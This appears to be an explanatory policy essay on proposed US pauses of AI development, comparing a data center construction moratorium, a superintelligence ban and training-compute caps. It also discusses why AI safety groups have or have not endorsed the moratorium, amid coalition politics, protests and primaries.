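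A good cap on training compute would count training done after the initial run, as SB 53 does. Otherwise a developer could stop the initial run just short of the cap and then use as much compute again for reinforcement learning. The cap would also need to count the compute used to train any existing model a developer builds on, so that a company couldn't download a large open-weight model and continue training it without counting the compute already used.

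Limits based on training compute would miss some gains. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or have a finished model use more computation before it replies. The limits would also miss experiments, as long as each is small. Experiments use much more of a developer's research compute than final training runs do, so a cap could leave most research unrestricted and give developers a strong reason to look for better methods.

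A construction freeze does better on this point because it limits the total number of chips. That restricts experiments, reinforcement learning and the number of AI agents that can work as researchers, without anyone having to classify the work. Someone who thinks the main danger is one enormous training run should prefer a cap, but anyone who fears hundreds of thousands of AI agents doing research at once has more reason to want a limit on chips, or a rule like Amodei's on using new models to build newer ones.

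### Who could lift the limits

The construction freeze would last until Congress had passed laws on issues ranging from AI safety to union jobs. The pause in the superintelligence bill would depend on the executive branch, ending once the new department was fully staffed and had its rules in place. That condition is more relevant, but a president would have great influence over it. A president could shorten the pause by filling the department quickly and approving weak rules, or extend it for years by leaving a few posts empty. Full staffing is also an odd requirement because few federal departments ever reach it.

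The ban on superintelligence would be permanent unless Congress repealed it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the bill largely for this reason. He has called for an AI agency since 2023, and in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, but rejects a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Sanders and Casar want other countries to adopt the ban too, and their bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. American companies would have to comply without waiting for those agreements.

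The halt in MIRI's draft would last until the countries involved believed they could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Amodei's plan would need no condition for ending because it is a permanent system of checks with short delays. Companies could accept that much more easily than an indefinite halt. It would also be more vulnerable to failure, since the officials who could block a training run might never do so.

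A cap on training compute is also easier to lift gradually. Regulators can raise it in steps, for example from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and test the models at each step. That would reduce the risk of a compute overhang, a sudden jump in AI capabilities that could follow a pause, though developers would probably have installed many more chips in the meantime. To lift a construction freeze the same way, Congress would have to add a similar schedule and ration megawatts, which is much clumsier than rationing training compute.

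### A freeze as a stopgap

Congress could combine the two approaches by freezing construction while the government developed a way to verify limits on training. The government could enforce a freeze immediately, and the freeze would make verification easier because officials could count and register the country's chips while the total was nearly constant.

The stopgap is hard to justify, though, for a purely American cap. Five developers account for most frontier training, and they could start filing sworn reports within weeks of a new law. A one-year freeze would delay them by only about five months. It would also push companies to rent scattered capacity, link distant sites and move work overseas, which would make training harder to track. Congress could instead allow new data centers on the condition that developers register the chips, admit inspectors and install monitoring equipment,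 which would make the newest and most powerful sites the easiest to check.

The stopgap makes more sense between countries. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1972, when they wanted to limit nuclear missiles but would not let each other's inspectors in. They agreed to a five-year ban on starting new silos for long-range missiles, because satellites could count silos. The agreement did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count, and it allowed both sides to modernize their missiles. Each put more warheads on its missiles, and by the end of the decade both had at least twice as many strategic warheads as at the start.

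A mutual freeze on new data centers could begin with the United States and China checking each other's building sites by satellite. But it could fail if companies put faster chips in existing buildings and used better algorithms. China would also give up less than the United States, because it is shorter of chips than of buildings and has been adding far less computing power each year. American negotiators might reasonably want limits on Chinese chip production in return.

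A temporary freeze would need a deadline, because without one there would be much less pressure to finish the verification system that the freeze was meant to allow time for. Congress could let the freeze expire after 18 months, or earlier if inspectors were ready to enforce a cap. Companies would then have a reason to help the inspectors, because that would let them build sooner. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would give them no such reason, because helping the inspectors would not end its freeze.

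## Why AI safety groups have or have not endorsed the moratorium

AI safety groups try to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, and several want companies to stop developing it for a time. As of early December 2026, however, none of nine prominent groups was known to have endorsed the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to freeze data center construction.

The sponsors clearly hoped to appeal to AI safety groups. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill cite two statements from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. In an open letter of March 2023, the institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025, it called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and until the public wants them to. Neither statement asks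 anyone to stop building data centers, and being cited in the bill doesn't mean the institute supports it.

### What the groups have asked for

| Organization | Position on a national data center moratorium | What it has asked for |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | None known | A treaty to pause advanced general-purpose AI |
| PauseAI US | None known | A treaty to pause frontier AI |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | None known | An international ban on large training runs (November 2025) |
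| Future of Life Institute | None known | A six-month training pause (March 2023); a ban on superintelligence (October 2025) |
| ControlAI | None known | A ban on superintelligence |
| Center for AI Safety | None known | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority (May 2023) |
| Encode | None known | Freedom for states to regulate AI (2025) |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Prefers guardrails and transparency (undated) | Openness about data center deals; AI safeguards |
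| Alliance for Secure AI | None known | A cautious approach to AI, with safeguards |

A group with no known position may support the bill, oppose it or never have discussed it.

PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organizations with different leaders. PauseAI, an international federation of mostly volunteer groups, wants a binding treaty and does not ask any country to pause alone. The moratorium would be a national law, although its export ban is meant to slow other countries too. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, also wants a treaty, which would pause frontier development until "representative oversight can be put in place", according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*. PauseAI US also lobbies in Washington, and its fundraising page lists 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters.

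Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies both parties for AI safeguards, comes closest to disagreeing with the moratorium. Its release *New poll on data centers* promotes the finding that voters prefer guardrails and transparency to moratoriums. Brad Carson, the group's president, criticizes nondisclosure agreements, secret talks over tax subsidies, and energy costs passed on to other customers, but says data centers "can bring benefits to communities". The group has also published a guide for residents who want a say in where data centers go.

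Carson's remarks are about how towns should deal with developers. They don't mention Sanders's bill or the dangers of advanced AI, so they aren't a statement against the bill. The poll is also weak evidence that voters dislike moratoriums, because people can want both transparency and a pause. In the October poll in Ohio, most respondents favored a temporary ban.

In 2025, some of these groups campaigned against a different "AI moratorium," which would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Encode, an advocacy group founded by students, warned that the measure would leave people exposed to deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud, in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Encode's opposition to a ban on state AI laws doesn't indicate whether it would support a ban on data center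 construction.

### What a freeze could give the safety movement

The simplest reason to endorse the moratorium is that it could give researchers more time to study how to control AI systems and diplomats more time to negotiate. A complete two-year freeze might delay frontier training by about a year, and people who think better algorithms depend heavily on having more chips expect a longer delay. Someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity might think a year's delay worthwhile even if it reduced that chance only slightly.

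However, the bill has almost no chance of becoming law before January 2029, so it can't slow AI development during the next two years, which some safety advocates consider the most dangerous. For now, a group's main reason to endorse it would be its effect on politics.

The moratorium might create leverage for AI safety, since Congress would have to pass safety reviews, among other measures, before companies could build again. But a later Congress could settle for cheaper electricity, which is all Hawley asks for. If nobody in the coalition cared much about dangerous AI, its members would probably trade away safety first. That is a good reason for safety groups to join early, while the coalition is still deciding what to demand.

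Endorsing the moratorium would also give AI safety groups a much larger audience. On September 23, 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a data center reportedly meant for Meta. More than 100 people spoke, and the meeting ran past two in the morning, according to Understanding AI. The township adopted a six-month moratorium in November, and the developer later withdrew. The largest AI safety protest in American history, held six months after the Howell meeting, drew about 200 people.

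Public support matters because a politician can agree with a safety group and still do nothing. PauseAI's leaders say a member of the European Parliament accepted their case but wanted more public support before acting. A lawmaker who already hears from hundreds of voters about data centers might find it easier to raise the risks of AI in the same speech.

One reader of Purser's essay in Asterisk compared this kind of alliance to the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement for more housing. Its members include developers, free-market advocates, young renters and some socialists, and they cooperate because they all want more homes, even though a few can't stand one another. Each new apartment block gives them all something they want. The moratorium's coalition lacks this kind of shared success, because a town that blocks a data center may get everything it wanted while the company trains the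 same model in another state. Understanding AI notes that residents who win such a fight may not stay involved in larger questions about AI.

Supporters also hope the bill will make a pause a normal topic for politicians to discuss. Sanders has long raised dangers that others considered outside the responsibilities of his office. As mayor of Burlington, Vermont, he wrote to President Ronald Reagan in October 1982 that nuclear weapons could "destroy all life on the planet", as Purser recalls in Asterisk. A debate in Congress about stopping AI data center construction would also show foreign governments that the United States might consider limits, which could make a treaty seem more achievable.

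So far the effect on other politicians has been modest. Otterbein and Thompson (2026) found in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the question in August. Some party strategists feared that the issue would catch Democrats unprepared in 2028. If Ocasio-Cortez runs, she would be an exception, and her rivals might have to take a position on both the moratorium and a pause.

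### Objections from within the movement

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe still think the moratorium is the wrong bill to support. They doubt that a few months of delay would help much without a plan for using the time. The bill would not set up a safety research program or start treaty talks. Companies would keep improving their algorithms, so a pause could end with more capable models and governments no better prepared.

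That objection applies to nearly any pause, including the six-month one the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. It is more serious here because the bill would also require Congress to settle labor, climate and electricity policy during the moratorium, leaving less attention for AI safety.

Critics also point out that an American freeze would not stop construction in China. If somebody is going to build dangerously powerful AI, these critics would rather it be a company that employs safety researchers in a country with a free press. They also worry that a pause would let developers of open-weight models catch up. Criminals could then download models able to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and remove the safeguards.

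The main reply to objections against the moratorium is that the bill also includes a chip export ban. A commenter on Purser's Asterisk essay argued that Purser had underestimated the ban, and that with it the bill was "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". The commenter also thought the United States had little to lose by restricting chips more tightly, because China was already trying as hard as it could to make its own.

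Purser agreed that the bill would slow AI at least slightly if it could pass. But she repeated her objection to the labor and environmental conditions and asked why the United States should not use export controls purely for safety. The reader answered that the conditions for receiving chips begin with AI safety and "existential risks" and that Sanders seemed to care about those most.

The reader is probably right about Sanders, but the order of the conditions would have no legal effect. Safety groups that want an international agreement therefore have good reason to prefer export controls tied only to safety.

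The two also disagreed about how Bernie Sanders presents the bill. The reader objected that Purser had quoted his February statement instead of the March release, in which his Senate office put the safety of humanity first. Purser said she chose the earlier statement because it showed which concerns he put before the public. By June there was some new evidence for her view. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House office had replaced "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability" in its summary of the bill's safety condition, although the bill kept the original phrase. Safety advocates who hope to spread their message through the campaign can reasonably worry that the message will become weaker.

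### Water, parties and political capital

Many safety advocates think complaints about data centers' water use are exaggerated. Water is the reason for local opposition that press accounts mention most often, according to an analysis by the news site Heatmap cited by Understanding AI. Data centers use little water compared with farms or factories. The campaign group Food & Water Watch projects that they will use 720 billion gallons a year by 2028, or about 2 billion gallons a day. That is less than 1 percent of the 322 billion gallons a day that the US Geological Survey estimated the country withdrew in 2015, though one large site could still strain a dry county.

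Safety groups ask lawmakers to trust them about dangers that nobody can yet observe, so signing a letter with claims they considered misleading would damage the credibility they most depend on. A group could avoid this by endorsing the bill in its own statement, giving only the reasons it believes. Opponents would probably still quote the coalition's water figures against the group.

Another worry is that voters will come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Safety groups could then lose the support from both parties that helped defeat a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes opponents of the ban ranging from Sanders and Markey to Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. Republicans appeared to have enough votes to pass the ban without any Democrats, but Hawley and several other Republicans rebelled, and the Senate removed it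 by 99 votes to 1.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI seek support on the right. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the alliance, told Woolf that some conservatives object to AI because they believe God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Those voters might accept strict limits on superintelligence, but they have much less reason to want union apprenticeships or a climate test for data centers.

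Republicans joined the 2025 fight against the ban on state laws even though Sanders was part of it. Each side had its own reasons for opposing the ban, and neither had to accept the other's program. The moratorium bill is harder to support across party lines because it requires Congress to pass the whole list.

The movement against data centers is much less partisan than the bill. In June 2026, the conservative group Humans First was planning rallies in at least 13 places in support of an "America First AI policy", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). A former Tea Party leader co-founded the group. On July 18, protesters gathered at 142 sites in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). A safety organization could therefore support a freeze in principle without choosing a party.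 Supporting this bill without doing so would be much harder, because its sponsors are all Democrats except Sanders, who caucuses with them.

Small safety groups must also decide how to use their time and influence against opponents with far more money. Woolf reports that Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others pledged $200 million in August 2025 to two political committees that would target politicians skeptical of AI. A safety group that meets a Republican senator once a year may get to make only one request. If it asks for a construction freeze that Trump would veto, it can't use that meeting to ask for mandatory testing or controls on chips.

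Endorsing the moratorium could also lose these groups allies inside AI companies, where safety advocates have traditionally relied on persuading researchers and executives. Many of the employees who signed the July letter might accept a pause that applied to every developer, but fewer would support a freeze that could leave Anthropic without the compute it has planned for while Google kept its own.

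A group can avoid most of these drawbacks by letting others campaign for the moratorium. If the bill makes politicians more willing to discuss a pause, and makes licenses or safety tests look moderate by comparison, safety groups benefit whether or not they endorse it. This strategy is sensible for any single group, but it works only while others keep campaigning for the bill, and it leaves safety advocates with little say in what the bill contains.

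### Protests and primaries

The two movements have cooperated in public a few times, with mixed results. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a left-leaning British group, led a march in London past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI counted about 300 marchers. At a meeting afterward, people who had come because of AI's present harms also took up the demand for a pause, which pleased PauseAI's leaders.

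Understanding AI quoted Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI could destroy humanity, as saying that most of the speeches at the march were "frankly dumb". He disliked what he saw as a general left-wing attack on big technology companies and didn't want to support it. Hazelden was willing to work with people he disagreed with, but felt that the other group wasn't cooperating in return. One marcher's complaint doesn't show how common that feeling was, but critics of an alliance predict this reaction.

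The "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco on March 21 was more narrowly about AI safety. About 200 people attended, compared with around 25 at earlier American protests of its kind. David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who helped organize it, and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters. Some speakers talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, but most of the people Understanding AI interviewed were mainly afraid of AI taking over the world.

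Several people at the San Francisco protest were excited to "have Bernie on our side", but they were praising Sanders rather than endorsing his bill, which he and Ocasio-Cortez presented four days later. The organizers instead wanted each AI company to agree to pause if all the others did. Michaël Trazzi, who led them, had chosen a demand he thought the companies' leaders and employees could support.

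Trazzi had tried the same approach in September 2025, when he and another protester held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined. He replied, "I think so." Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez quote a similar statement by Hassabis in their bill. The hunger strike may have had little to do with his answer, but the bill shows that politicians can use support for a conditional pause to argue for something much stricter.

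The two camps have sometimes been on opposite sides in elections. Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, who challenged Representative Valerie Foushee in a Democratic primary in North Carolina. A political committee led by Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported Foushee, who won narrowly in March 2026. In San Francisco, State Senator Scott Wiener ran for Nancy Pelosi's House seat against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Wiener had written SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

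These races are limited evidence of a split. Voters and donors had many other reasons to choose between the candidates, and Chakrabarti's old job doesn't prove that Ocasio-Cortez supported him. Still, in the same month that Sanders introduced his bill, Carson's committee spent money against a candidate Sanders had endorsed, which can't have made it easier to build an alliance.

Cooperation between AI safety groups and unions is possible but limited. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024, although its fight with the studios had been about digital replicas and pay. But Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's warnings about human survival were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some of them think AI companies exaggerate what their products can do, and they see talk of extinction as more advertising.

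Wimbish and Dayen (2026) raised the same suspicion in September in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*. They suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast, not because they feared their models. They also asked why Democrats should panic when they could use existing laws. A company short of cash might welcome a slower race, but Hinton, Bengio and the safety groups gave similar warnings and had no data centers to pay for.

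### After the superintelligence bill

None of the nine groups is known to have changed its position on the data center moratorium since the midterms, but Sanders has moved much further toward them. In an August letter, he warned three chief executives that the Senate would act if they didn't pause (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*). A month later, he and Casar introduced the superintelligence bill.

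Since September, Congress has had a bill that would pause advanced AI development directly. Its aims are close to what the Future of Life Institute, MIRI and ControlAI had already sought, although MIRI wants an international agreement rather than an American law. The bill also undercuts one of the best arguments a safety group could make in the spring for endorsing the data center moratorium, which was that nothing else in Congress came closer to a pause.

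The moratorium's one remaining advantage is that many more people have organized against data centers than against large training runs. Safety groups could try to interest those people in the superintelligence bill without endorsing a construction freeze. They would have to persuade people who came to a meeting about well water or electricity prices that the AI models in the data center matter more, and the local campaigns offer little evidence of whether they could.

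The moratorium's sponsors could make it more attractive to safety groups when they reintroduce it in 2027, for example by requiring approval before training and tying the freeze and the export ban to safety alone. But removing the labor and climate conditions would give unions and environmental groups less reason to support the bill.
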